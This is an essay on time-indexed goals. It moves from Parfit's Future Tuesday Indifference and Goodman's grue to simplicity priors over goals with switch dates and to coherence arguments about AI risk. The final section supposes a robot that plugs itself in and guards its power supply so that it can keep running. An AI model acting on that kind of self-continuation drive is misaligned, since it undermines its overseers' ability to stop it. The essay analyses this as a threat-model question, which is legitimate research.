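Parfit compares the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays with two others. The first cares half as much about anything more than a year away. He would rather have three weeks of pain in 13 months than two weeks in 11 months, because he counts the three weeks as only a week and a half. Two months later, both ordeals are less than a year away, so he counts both in full and his preference reverses. The second man gives generously to disaster victims who live within a mile of his home and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further out. As long as he doesn't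 move house, his line stays where it is and he never changes his mind, so his fault can't be inconsistency. Parfit objects that both men, like the Tuesday man, care less about some suffering only because of when or where it happens, and draw a line where the suffering itself doesn't change.

The diamond-then-paperclip agent is most like the man with the one-mile limit. It gives full value to a diamond finished a minute before T and none to one finished a minute after, but the cutoff stays fixed at T.

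Ordinary impatience has no such sharp cutoff, since people's concern fades gradually as an event gets further away. In the book, Parfit allows that this may be easier to defend. He is less lenient in Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), where he says that the extra distance is no reason to postpone an ordeal if postponing it makes it worse. He also says that indifference to future Tuesdays is like ordinary impatience but "more obviously arbitrary".

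Parfit uses the Tuesday man to argue against a view he attributes to Hume's followers, that a desire is irrational only if it involves a mistake in belief or reasoning. Chappell's *Parfit's Ethics* describes subjectivist assumptions about reasons as commonplace. If our reasons come only from our present desires, the Tuesday man makes no mistake, because his beliefs are true and his choice gets him what he wants. Parfit thinks the man obviously does make a mistake, and concludes that some reasons must come from elsewhere. On Parfit's view, the man has a reason to avoid the worse pain because it is worse, whether or not he cares. The man may still be intelligent and good at planning.

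### One week of choices

Suppose on a Wednesday a dentist offers the man two appointments. He can come next Tuesday without an anaesthetic and suffer 10 units of pain, or come the day after that with an anaesthetic and suffer 1. A second man has the same choice, but he never minds pain on a Tuesday, even while he is feeling it. The table shows how much pain each man counts against each appointment.

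| Day of judging | Tuesday appointment, Parfit's man | Tuesday appointment, second man | Wednesday appointment, either man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday to Monday | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tuesday morning | 10 | 0 | 1 |

For six days, both men say they prefer the Tuesday appointment, so their answers don't distinguish them. One fixed utility function that leaves out pain on Tuesdays would represent all their answers. On Tuesday morning, Parfit's man wants the Wednesday appointment instead. He has learned nothing new, but Tuesday is now today, so its pain counts as much to him as Wednesday's. His attitude to Tuesday's pain is now-relative, which makes him time-inconsistent. The second man has a time-indexed goal and goes to the dentist as planned.

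The inconsistency can leave Parfit's man worse off. Like the hyperbolic agent, he may pay to change his booking and pay again to change it back, unless he foresees the second change. But foresight also gives him a reason to commit himself in advance. The dentist might offer to make the Tuesday booking irrevocable if the man has an uncomfortable examination on Monday, which causes 0.5 units of pain. He agrees, because 0.5 is less than the 1 unit he would otherwise expect on Wednesday. He then suffers 10.5 units of pain instead of 1.

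A subjectivist who counts future desires can also object to this choice. On Tuesday the man will want not to be in agony, and if that desire gives him a reason now, he should book Wednesday. Parfit discusses such an idea, that the force of a reason extends over time, as a possible defence of the theory that each person should do what is best for himself. So his example is not decisive against every desire-based theory.

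The second man is a harder test because he never has a desire that conflicts with the Tuesday appointment. If he is irrational, it must be for some reason other than conflicting desires.

### Street's reply

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* tries to describe the Tuesday man in enough detail that he stops looking irrational. Street calls people like him "ideally coherent eccentrics", meaning people whose values are bizarre but don't conflict with each other. As a constructivist, she thinks that what someone has reason to do depends on what that person values, so she can't say that a fully coherent person's values are simply wrong. A commenter on exapologist's blog (2013) who finds her constructivism appealing names these eccentrics as a potential difficulty for it.

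According to the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street distinguishes two ways of filling in the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets having booked the operation. The Monday self schemes to make the Tuesday self suffer, and the Tuesday self tries to undo the scheme. This raises the moral question of whether the Monday self may impose agony on someone who will object to it, much as the young Russian's document raised a question about what he may impose on his older self.

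In the other version, which matches the second man at the dentist, the man, whom Street calls Indy, has the same preferences all week. When the pain comes on Tuesday, he feels it but stays calm, somewhat like a Buddhist monk detaching himself from the pain of hot coals. Some strange evolutionary history might explain why his attitude to pain changes each week. His plans, foresight and feelings on the day all agree, so although we might find him odd, it is hard to say what he is getting wrong.

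The post's author replies that Indy is indifferent because his pain feels different on Tuesdays, not because of the date itself. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one day that pain no longer troubled him and infer that it was Tuesday. So he may have the ordinary preference for having pain when it won't make him suffer. Parfit could accept this, since on his account nobody is irrational for not minding a sensation. If Indy doesn't mind Tuesday's pain, he isn't choosing the worse of two ordeals.

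To remove the difference in feeling, the author imagines a machine that can produce any experience, and asks the man to choose:

1. On Tuesday, the machine gives him intense suffering. It also makes him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself.
2. On Wednesday, the machine gives him moderate suffering.

If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays, and he only seemed indifferent because he normally doesn't suffer then. If he chooses the intense suffering, the comparison with the monk no longer makes him look reasonable. A reader who had pictured the detached Indy comments that the detached Indy casts serious doubt on Parfit's claims, but that the new version does seem irrational.

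The example shows that the defence can't rest on the monk alone, but it doesn't show that a man who chooses the intense suffering is incoherent. He knows what it will be like, and before, during and after it he considers it less important to avoid than moderate suffering on a Wednesday. (During the experience he thinks it is Wednesday, so he may object, but his objection rests on a false belief.) The author's only remaining argument is that the choice seems irrational, and a constructivist can answer that it seems so only to people with different values. This leaves the original disagreement between Parfit and Street about whether suffering gives a person a reason to avoid it even when nothing in his own values does.

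### Neutrality between times

Someone might try to settle the matter by appealing to the more general principle of temporal neutrality. *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (Brink, 2010) describes this as the requirement to have equal concern for all parts of a person's life, so that the timing of a benefit or harm does not matter in itself. Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." Frank Ramsey considered temporal bias ethically indefensible, and John Rawls considered neutrality part of being rational.

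Neutrality still allows a person to treat different times differently. Sidgwick allowed people to give less weight to future goods because they are less certain, and more weight to a week in which they will be better able to enjoy themselves. Brink adds that equal concern for the whole life can favour putting the good things later, if a life that improves is better than one that declines even when both contain the same goods. He considers this possibility coherent but doesn't defend it. In all these cases the date matters because something else depends on it, which isn't true for the Tuesday man.

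Brink discusses the argument that people should be neutral between times because they are compensated for their own sacrifices. If I go to the dentist now to avoid worse pain later, I make the sacrifice and also get the benefit. Robert Nozick argued against utilitarianism that sacrificing one person for another is different, because the person who loses gets nothing back. By the compensation standard, avoiding 1 unit of pain does not make up for the 10 units the same man suffers at the Tuesday appointment.

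Sidgwick saw that if an egoist may ask why he should give up his own happiness for another person's, he may also have to explain why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater one later. Parfit develops this into an argument that the self-interest theory is an unstable hybrid, because it lets an agent favour himself over other people but not the present over other times. He prefers a theory that starts from the agent's present aims but counts some desires as irrational and others as required. On that theory, reason could still require equal concern for all parts of one's life, though this need not be one's strongest concern.

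Critics of temporal neutrality often appeal to the bias toward the future, which is much more common than indifference to Tuesdays. Most people would rather learn that a long, painful operation is behind them than that a shorter one is ahead. Sidgwick thought equal concern for all times was the most prominent element in the common idea of pursuing pleasure rationally. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, considers this almost certainly mistaken, because most people have robust preferences that conflict with equal concern. According to *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias*, Parfit and Meghan Sullivan both think people give past events no weight at all, and several other philosophers consider the bias at least permissible. Sullivan and Brink are among those who raise problems for defending it.

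If the bias towards the future is rational, then reason can't require perfect neutrality between times, and anyone who wants to condemn the Tuesday man needs a narrower principle. Defenders of the bias often point to the structure of time, in which the past differs from the future. Tuesdays don't differ from Wednesdays in any comparable way. But in *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2025) finds it surprisingly hard to justify the common-sense view that some ways of caring about time are rational and others are not.

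Neutrality barely applies to diamonds and paperclips, because it concerns benefits and harms within a life, and making a paperclip doesn't obviously benefit the agent. But Sidgwick's principle is compatible with different views of what is good for someone, including the view that it is getting what they prefer. On that view, an agent for which k is 1 seems perfectly neutral, since it gives a December diamond and a January paperclip the same weight.

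### Inconsistent, arbitrary or without a reason

Calling a goal irrational can mean that the agent's preferences conflict, that it treats like cases differently, or that it has no reason to want what it wants. One of these complaints can apply without the others. The agent with hyperbolic discounting contradicts its earlier plans but draws no sharp line between dates. Indy has consistent preferences, but if he really chose the intense suffering on the machine, he would be drawing an arbitrary line. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, always and everywhere, is consistent and draws no line between dates, but we can still ask why anyone should want so many.

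The diamond-then-paperclip agent isn't inconsistent on either Parfit's or Street's premises, because it judges every day by the same utility function throughout.

Whether its switch date is arbitrary on Parfit's premises depends on why diamonds are worth making. If they are worth making because they are beautiful, a diamond made in January is as beautiful as one made in December, and the agent draws an arbitrary line. If a customer needs diamonds by the end of December and paperclips from January, the date marks a real difference and there is nothing arbitrary about it. (A date can also make a goal longer to state, but that is a different sense of "arbitrary".)

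Perhaps the agent never had any reason to make either diamonds or paperclips. The complaint then applies equally to an agent that always wants only diamonds, so the switch date isn't the problem. Parfit thinks it irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, but he is generous about what might be worth wanting. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of someone who would simply like there to be parsley on the moon, and calls this "an excellent whim". He might be as generous to someone who liked the idea of diamonds until New Year and paperclips afterwards. This defence doesn't work for the Tuesday man, because agony is a strong reason against his choice, whereas making a paperclip in January need not hurt anyone.

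On Street's premises, an arbitrary line is a mistake only if it conflicts with something else the agent values. The formula D + k × P contains nothing about treating like cases alike, so the agent has no reason to reconsider its switch date. A person with the same goal might have such a reason. Most people who noticed that they would stop caring about diamonds at midnight would want to know why, and if they found no answer, their own dislike of arbitrary distinctions would give them a reason to change their minds.

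## How many extra bits a switch date costs

A commenter on *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, the cups puzzle, compares "cups until 2025, thenceforth paperclips" with an order to make grue cups, where "grue" means green until 2025 and blue after that. The word comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about prediction. The comparison suggests an objection unrelated to incoherence, that time-indexed goals seem more complicated than constant ones. If simple goals are more likely than complicated ones, someone guessing an unknown agent's goal should rarely guess one with a switch date.

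### Goodman's riddle

Suppose a gemmologist examines hundreds of emeralds before a certain time t and finds them all green. She concludes that all emeralds are green. Now call a thing grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald in her notebook is also grue, so her notes seem to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well. But an emerald that she first examines after t should be green on one hypothesis and blue on the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* points out, we could define infinitely many such words, with similarly incompatible predictions. (Nothing has to change colour at t. An emerald examined earlier stays green, and stays grue.)

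Anyone who infers an agent's goal from its behaviour may be unable to tell whether that goal will change later. An agent that makes diamonds all through December may want diamonds always, or it may want diamonds until New Year and paperclips afterwards. Its behaviour in December fits both goals unless it has some way to prepare for January.

Rudolf Carnap responded to Goodman by excluding words whose definitions refer to a particular time or place. This rules out "grue", whose definition refers to t, and allows "green". But whether a word's definition refers to t depends on which words one starts with. A thing is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" refers to t, because a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.

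Goodman's own answer was that we prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. This explains our habits without implying that green is simpler than grue. Computer science has a measure of simplicity that might support the stronger claim that green is simpler.

### Description length and the simplicity prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal computer, which is one that can imitate any other. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, defines it as

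K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

where U is the computer, p is a program and ℓ(p) is its length. A string of one million ones has low complexity, because a short program can print it. For a random string, there is usually no better method than listing its bits one by one.

The description length of a goal is the length of the shortest program that takes a history and returns its utility. No program can compute this length for every goal, so the counts below are the lengths of sensible descriptions, and shorter ones may exist.

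A simplicity prior turns these lengths into probabilities by giving each hypothesis a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so one extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind for predicting sequences in the 1960s. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends it on the grounds that it follows both Occam's razor, by favouring simple hypotheses, and Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence. Applying the prior to goals extends this idea by treating the agent's goal as another hypothesis that an onlooker has to guess.

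Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives two toy Python programs that show how much a switch adds to a program's length. A program that prints zeros forever takes two lines. A program that prints ten zeros and then ones forever takes six, because it also needs a counter, a test for whether the counter has passed 9, and an instruction to print a one. Moving the switch from the tenth place to the ten-millionth only requires replacing the 9 with a larger number, which adds a few digits.

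### What the date costs

Unlike a program for "diamonds, always", a program for "diamonds until T, then paperclips" needs a definition of a paperclip, a branch that tests whether T has passed, and the date T. It also needs the exchange rate k, unless k is 1. A value such as 0.3719 takes a dozen bits or more.

The number of extra bits depends on how many dates there are to choose from. Picking one of n equally long descriptions takes about log₂ n bits. Ten thousand years contain about 3.65 million days, so specifying an exact day takes about 22 bits. If the switch can come only at the start of a year, the date takes about 13 bits, and if it can come at any second, about 38.

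These figures assume that the language already confines T to a period of 10,000 years. If it doesn't, the program also has to mark where the number ends. One way is to state the number's length first, writing each binary digit of the length twice and then adding an end marker. The length here is 22, or 10110 in binary, so this takes another 12 bits.

"Day 1,000,000" has a shorter description than most seven-digit days, so a switch on that day takes fewer extra bits to specify. Hutter mentions that after any amount of regular data, Solomonoff's predictor gives a break in the pattern at time t a probability of at least about 2 to the power −K(t). It therefore predicts relatively badly at times that are easy to describe, even if the pattern continues. Someone using this prior to guess an agent's goal would likewise assign a higher probability to a switch on day 1,000,000 than to one on day 1,374,209.

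The program also has to determine the date. If a history is a numbered list of days, the date is the position in the list. If a history is a description of every particle in the world, the program needs a definition of a day and a starting point, which could take much more than 22 bits.

More complicated schedules need not cost more than a single switch:

| Schedule over 10,000 years | Bits for the timing, apart from the branch |
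|---|---|
| Switch once, on any day | About 22 |
| Switch once, at the start of any year | About 13 |
| Diamonds on odd days, paperclips on even days | A few |
| Paperclips on one weekday, diamonds on the others | A few more |
| A coin toss for each day | About 3.65 million |

The alternating agent changes its target millions of times, but one short rule covers all the changes. The random schedule has no such rule, so the program has to contain the whole list, at one bit a day. Most schedules are like the random one. Of the 2ⁿ possible schedules for n days, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits.

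### Separating the date from the second goal

Comparing "diamonds, then paperclips" with "diamonds, always" overstates how many bits the date adds, because the first goal also has to define paperclips. A fairer comparison is with "diamonds plus paperclips, always", which needs both definitions and an exchange rate but no date.

Suppose, for illustration, that defining a diamond takes 500 bits, defining a paperclip takes 2,000, counting and adding take 20, a branch takes 10, a date takes 22, and k is 1.

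| Goal | Bits |
|---|---|
| Diamonds, always | 520 |
| Diamonds plus paperclips, always | 2,520 |
| Diamonds until T, then paperclips | 2,552 |
| Paperclips, always | 2,020 |
| Paperclips until T, then as few as possible | 2,053 |

By these numbers, the time index adds 32 bits and the second target adds 2,000. The last goal resembles that of Armstrong's agent, which wants paperclips on some days and not on others. It needs no second definition, only a minus sign, which is one bit in the table. This makes it shorter than "diamonds plus paperclips, always", so a time-indexed goal can be simpler than a constant one.

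The number of bits a second target adds depends on how it relates to the first. Once a program defines diamond, it can define graphite in relatively few extra bits, because both are arrangements of carbon atoms. A program for "diamonds until T, then graphite" may therefore be only slightly longer than one for "diamonds, always".

### One date and all dates together

Under a simplicity prior, 22 extra bits divide a goal's weight by 2²², or about 4.2 million. This factor applies when estimating how likely an agent is to switch on one particular day in the next 10,000 years, if that day has no special description.

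An onlooker is more likely to ask whether the agent will switch at all. To answer that, we add up the weights of all the goals that differ only in T. There are about 3.65 million of them, each with 1/4.2 million of the weight it would have if the date took no bits to specify, so together they have about 87% of that weight. The penalty for the date almost disappears, leaving mainly the penalty for the branch and the second target. The date penalty would disappear completely with a code that wasted no 22-bit strings on days outside the period.

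In the table, the goal of the agent that turns against paperclips at T is 33 bits longer than "paperclips, always", so any one version of it is about 8.6 billion times less probable. All the versions together are only about 2,400 times less probable. Both figures depend on the guess that a branch takes 10 bits. One more bit would double them, and one fewer would halve them.

The same addition works for the random schedules. Each schedule for n days takes n bits to specify, but there are 2ⁿ of them, so together they also recover the full weight. Before anyone has watched the agent, an agent with an arbitrary daily schedule is therefore roughly as likely as one with a single switch. But suppose it then makes only diamonds for 30 days. Only about one schedule in a billion begins that way, so the random schedules lose nearly all their weight. The single switches lose only the 30 dates that have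 passed, which are less than 0.001% of the total.

This is why a late switch is hard to rule out by observation. Each day of diamond-making eliminates only one of millions of possible dates. If the weight is spread evenly over the 10,000 years, it takes 5,000 years of diamond-making to halve the total.

### A language with a word for diaclips

All these counts depend on using a language in which diamonds and paperclips are easier to define than mixtures of the two. Goodman's argument about green and grue applies here. We can define a diaclip as a diamond made before T or a paperclip made from T on, and a clipmond as a paperclip made before T or a diamond made from T on. In a language with these two words as primitives, the time-indexed goal with k equal to 1 is just "diaclips, always", which is very short. The goal of always wanting diamonds becomes "diaclips until T and clipmonds afterwards",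 which takes a branch and a date.

Neth points out that a string of zeros is simpler than zeros followed by ones on a "natural" universal machine, but more complex on a "gruesome" one. Which string is simpler depends on the operations the machine's designer chose as primitive. So a time-indexed goal is more complex than the corresponding constant goal in some languages and less complex in others.

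The usual reply is the invariance theorem. If P and Q are two universal programming languages, then as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) states it, there is a constant c, called a translation constant, such that for every string x

|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c

This is because an interpreter for Q written in P, followed by the shortest Q program for x, is a P program for x. So K_P(x) exceeds K_Q(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with P and Q swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter, which depends on the two languages but not on x.

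The theorem is powerful for long objects, since a c of 10,000 bits hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a billion bits. But changing the language can shift a comparison between two goals by up to 2c, because one goal's description may get shorter by c while the other's gets longer by c. The two goals here differ by about 32 bits, so the theorem guarantees that the constant goal stays simpler only if c is below 16. That guarantee doesn't cover the diaclip language, in which the order is reversed.

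Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains the limit by the order in which we choose the machines and the sequence. If we fix two machines first, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to nothing as the sequences get longer, but if we choose the machines after fixing a sequence, the difference "can be literally anything". The second case applies when we ask about a particular goal.

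Defenders of the simplicity prior can answer that evidence will eventually correct a bad choice of language, but with a switch date the correction comes too late to help predict what the agent will do after the switch. According to *The Relativity of Induction* (2020), the theorem is supposed to show that Bayesian updating overrides such differences after a finite number of steps. Yet two onlookers, one with a word for diamonds and one with a word for diaclips, can watch the same agent throughout December and still disagree on New Year's Eve about what it will make the next day. A single diamond on 1 January would settle the matter.

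Neth also objects to relying on convergence because the proofs that different Solomonoff priors come to agree apply to the exact priors, which no computer can calculate. Real reasoners would have to use computable approximations, and these don't always converge.

### Reasons to prefer one language

The constant goal counts as simpler only if there is some reason to prefer a language with a word for diamonds. Hutter considers finding "natural" universal machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest.

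Some philosophers hold that the world itself makes certain words more basic than others. W. V. Quine thought that green things form a natural kind and grue things don't. Richard Swinburne pointed out that we can tell that a thing is green without knowing the date, but not that it is grue. Similarly, a jeweller's diamond tester works the same way in any year, but a device that lights up only for diaclips has to contain a clock or get the date of manufacture from somewhere. Someone whose language treats "diaclip" as a basic word would need just as many parts to build that device.

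Physics gives a related reason. An agent that makes things has to know how they work, and as far as anyone knows, diamonds will be as hard after T as before it. This knowledge is awkward to state in the diaclip language, since whatever is true of diaclips changes at T. It is more sensible to define "diamond" once, which takes a branch and a date, and use the new word from then on. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* makes the same suggestion for speakers of grue and bleen. Once that definition is in place, "diamonds, always" needs no further date, so the two goals are about the same length in the diaclip language. In ordinary language, the constant goal is still about 32 bits shorter. So if we count the agent's knowledge along with its goal, the time-indexed goal is at best about as simple as the constant one.

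That seems to be the strongest argument for counting the date as extra bits. But it assumes that we should measure knowledge and goal together, and an onlooker could have reasons to measure the goal alone.

Another approach is to study the particular learner instead of looking for the best language. A learner that gets no information about the date can't represent a switch date at all, however few bits it takes to write one down. If the date is one of its inputs, a threshold on that input may be as easy to learn as anything else. Sterkenburg favours this approach, arguing that every practical learning method has its own restrictive biases and that we do better to study those than to treat them as approximations to a universal prior. Any computable predictor is biased towards short descriptions in some code, so calling a learner biased towards simplicity is not very informative until someone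 identifies the code. The neural networks in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) are biased towards functions that a common compression algorithm can shorten, but whether trained networks are biased towards simple goals is a separate question.

Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff's theory works. The predictor is reliable in the long run because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class, and other weightings that leave nothing out have the same guarantee. So even where the theory succeeds, it doesn't show that a goal with 22 more bits is four million times less likely to occur. That ratio comes from the code, and it applies to agents only if whatever produces them favours short descriptions in that code.

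### Goal, policy and agent

A short goal can produce complicated behaviour. "As many diamonds as possible" takes few words, but achieving it in the real world could require mines, presses and a lot of chemistry. Given a fixed world and a fixed method of planning, the policy can be much simpler than the goal, but it can't be much more complex, because "the best policy for this goal" already describes it.

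In the ten-day world, the agent that scored points for the items in existence never made a diamond and behaved exactly like an agent that only ever wants paperclips. Its time-indexed goal includes a second target, a branch, and a date, but none of these affects the policy. Conversely, a constant goal can need a policy that refers to the date, as when a factory built on day 10 would come too late to be useful.

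Counting bits also doesn't distinguish a time-indexed goal from a goal that will be replaced. The programs for both contain two counting functions, a date, and a branch, and differ only in whether the branch is inside or outside the utility function. They can be almost equally long, so a simplicity prior barely helps an observer decide between them.

An agent that can run a factory must contain a lot of knowledge, perhaps billions of bits. Adding 32 bits to a whole agent of a billion bits still divides its weight by about 4.3 billion, because the ratio between two weights depends only on the difference between the lengths.

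The agent's knowledge also matters because the goal can refer to it. If the agent already has a concept of a paperclip, its goal can replace the 2,000-bit definition with a pointer to that concept, which takes about 17 bits if there are 100,000 concepts to choose from. The date may then take more bits than the second target, which reverses the result in the table. If the agent keeps a calendar with important dates marked, the date takes fewer bits too, since choosing one of 30 marked days takes about 5 bits.

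A goal can leave the date out. The commenter who brought up grue cups suggests that if the agent doesn't know about the change in advance, we can describe its goal as producing whatever it is told to produce. This goal never changes, and it doesn't mention diamonds, paperclips or a switch date, because those are all in the orders. It needs a definition of an order and of who may give one, which could easily take more than 32 bits. The goal may also give the agent a reason to influence the orders.

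## A robot whose twitching maximises utility

A utility function over histories can express far more than a switch date. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote one that a robot maximises by doing nothing but twitching. The same method can produce a utility function that is maximised by any other pattern of behaviour.

Shah was answering an argument about advanced AI, which Grace reconstructs as follows. An agent does best by assigning consistent numbers to the things it cares about and maximising their expected sum. A highly capable AI system should therefore end up doing this, and so pursue some goal. If that goal differs from ours, the system's competence makes it dangerous. Shah objects to the step from maximising utility to pursuing a goal. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, and some behaviour is harmless, then we can't infer that a system is dangerous just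 because it maximises utility.

### The construction

Let π be the robot's policy, which is to twitch whatever has happened so far, and let

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π gives, and 0 otherwise

If the robot follows π, it gets a utility of 1 for certain, because π specifies an action for anything the robot might observe. No history is worth more than 1, so no other policy has a higher expected utility. The proof doesn't depend on π being about twitching, so it also works for an agent that always picks the option labelled "A", or for a thermostat.

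A variant gives the robot a point for each step at which it does what π says. This works if the robot runs for a fixed number of steps, but not if it can affect how long it runs. Suppose its battery lasts for 10 steps, but it will run for 50 steps in total if it spends step 3 plugging itself in.

| Utility function | Twitch until the battery dies | Plug in at step 3, twitch otherwise |
|---|---|---|
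| 1 if it never does anything but twitch | 1 | 0 |
| 1 for every twitch | 10 | 49 |
| 1 for every twitch before it first does something else | 10 | 2 |

A robot with the middle function would plug itself in, and it would have a reason to guard the socket and perhaps the power station. Shah's robot just twitches and lets its battery run down. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez stresses that the two robots are different, and that Shah agrees a robot trying to twitch for as long as possible would be dangerous.

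The twitching robot satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as any maximiser of expected utility does. Circular trades don't show that an agent is incoherent if its outcomes are whole histories. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo describes a traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. The traveller has paid $150 to end up where the trip began, but may simply like round trips if the outcomes are histories rather than cities. Grace points out that an airline doesn't exploit someone by selling them a flight to Paris and a flight home.

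Shah doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be harmless. He agrees that nobody would want to build a twitching robot, but that is a fact about the people who build robots and doesn't follow from the axioms.

### From the final state to every step

Many agents fall between one that cares only about the final state and one that cares about its exact sequence of actions. One way to compare them is to count the numbers someone must choose to specify each utility function. Suppose that each day for ten days an agent makes a diamond, a paperclip, a button or nothing.

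| What the utility depends on | Numbers to choose |
|---|---|
| What the agent makes on the last day | 4 |
| What it makes each day, with the same scores every day | 4 |
| What it makes each day, with new scores from T on | 8, and the date T |
| What it makes each day, with separate scores for every day | 40 |
| The whole history | 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 |

The goal D + k × P takes eight numbers and a date to specify, and six of the numbers are zero. It is much closer to a constant goal than to an arbitrary function over histories.

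However, the forty numbers in the row with separate daily scores are already enough to make any fixed sequence of ten actions optimal. We give 1 to whatever the agent makes on each day and 0 to everything else. If we don't limit how often a goal can change, we can therefore rationalise a robot that works through a fixed list of twitches by giving it a time-indexed goal with a switch date at nearly every step.

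Separate daily scores aren't enough when the agent reacts to events. Suppose it makes a diamond on day 2 if a visitor came on day 1, and a paperclip otherwise. A fixed pair of scores for day 2 can't rank the diamond higher after a visit and the paperclip higher without one. The utility function therefore has to depend on the past as well as the date, which is why Shah's construction uses whole histories.

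### No theorem requires states

Ngo wrote partly in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky had argued that strong optimisation should remove incoherence from an agent's behaviour if it harms the agent's performance and is easy to detect. He concluded that we should not expect to be able to predict how a highly optimised agent will contradict itself.

Ngo's objection is that this claim concerns an agent's observed behaviour over time, whereas the axioms concern its preferences at one moment, between lotteries it may never face. To apply them to behaviour, we need to decide what the outcomes are. He considers two possibilities:

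- Outcomes are states. Each state has a fixed value of its own, and its utility is that value plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. The past makes no difference, except as evidence.
- Outcomes are histories. No set of choices can then be incoherent, because some utility function gives the top score to exactly the histories in which the agent makes those choices.

Only the first version gives Yudkowsky's claim any content, but no coherence theorem requires an agent's utility to be over states. Such a requirement would also exclude some ordinary goals. An author might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment can't settle whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be missing or forged. A musician who wants to play a whole song won't be satisfied with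 playing the last note and falsely remembering the rest.

States have another problem, which is that nobody returns to exactly the same one. Ngo's traveller comes back to San Francisco a little older, perhaps sunburned, and with memories of the trip. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later can say that the second offer was different, because by then she remembered refusing the first. We normally ignore such differences, but the theorems don't tell us which ones to ignore. Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor guide to real behaviour. He prefers to ask whether an agent is goal-directed, a term that is openly a matter of judgement. (He later lost confidence that his two definitions were useful, but still stands by the broad argument.)

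Under Ngo's first version, the diamond-then-paperclip agent is coherent only if states include the date. But then the trip alone no longer shows that the traveller is incoherent, because San Francisco on Monday and San Francisco on Thursday are different states.

### A theorem about final states

If we do restrict utility to final states, coherence rules out a lot of behaviour. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell prove this for a simple world without chance that runs for a fixed number of steps. At each step the agent chooses an action, which may depend on the time and the current state. The current state and the action determine the next state. Only the final state has value.

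If every final state has the same value, all policies are optimal, so that case is trivial. The theorem has two parts:

1. Some policies are not optimal for any values of the final states except in the trivial case.
2. These are exactly the policies whose choices reveal inconsistent preferences linking all the final states, either directly or through a chain.

Suppose a diamond, a paperclip or a button lies on a table, and at each step the agent can swap it for either of the others. The agent always leaves the table alone. Assume this maximises the value of the object on the table at the end. If the agent starts with the diamond, it keeps it when it could have had the paperclip, so the diamond must be at least as valuable as the paperclip. If it starts with the paperclip, it keeps that, so the paperclip must be at least as valuable as the diamond. The same reasoning applies to the button,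 so all three must have the same value. A robot that twitches in the corner also leaves the table alone, so it isn't maximising any non-trivial value of the final object.

The general proof uses backward induction, with V(s, t) as the value of being in state s at time t:

V(s, t) = the largest V(s′, t + 1) among all states s′ within one step of s

At the final time, V is the value of the final state. A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest V.

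Now suppose that two different states at the same time both allow a move to A or to B, and the policy moves to A from one and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, A and B must be equally valuable, since each is chosen over the other. The value of A is the value of the final state that the policy reaches from A, and the same is true of B, so those two final states must have the same value. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, they all have the same value.

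For the converse, suppose the equalities don't connect all the final states. We put final states in the same group if the equalities force them to have the same value. The policy's choices may rank some groups above others, but these rankings can't form a cycle, because groups in a cycle would have to be equal and so would already be one group. We can therefore number the groups so that higher-ranked ones have higher numbers. With those numbers as values, the policy is optimal and the values aren't all the same.

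The theorem relies on the agent getting no rewards before the end. If we can choose a reward for each step freely, any policy is optimal for some non-trivial rewards. In the table example, suppose the values of the three objects differ by at most 10. A reward of 11 for each step at which the agent leaves the table alone then outweighs anything it could gain by a swap. Recording the past in the final state has a similar effect. If a tag on the table shows which object lay there at the start, "a diamond that was there all along" and "a diamond in place of a paperclip" are different final states. The agent could then leave the table alone because it values original objects.

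Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is a nontrivial requirement when an agent acts now for the sake of something far away in time. They compare this to electric fields. Any field can be produced by some arrangement of charges, but only certain fields are possible in regions without charges. Similarly, coherence constrains an agent's behaviour at times when nothing it directly cares about is happening. If an incoherent agent maximises any utility, it must mostly care about things close to its own actions, as the twitching robot does.

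The theorem extends fairly easily to policies that are only approximately optimal, if small differences in value replace exact equalities. It doesn't extend to an agent that is unsure which state it is in, because the proof depends on assigning a value to each earlier state.

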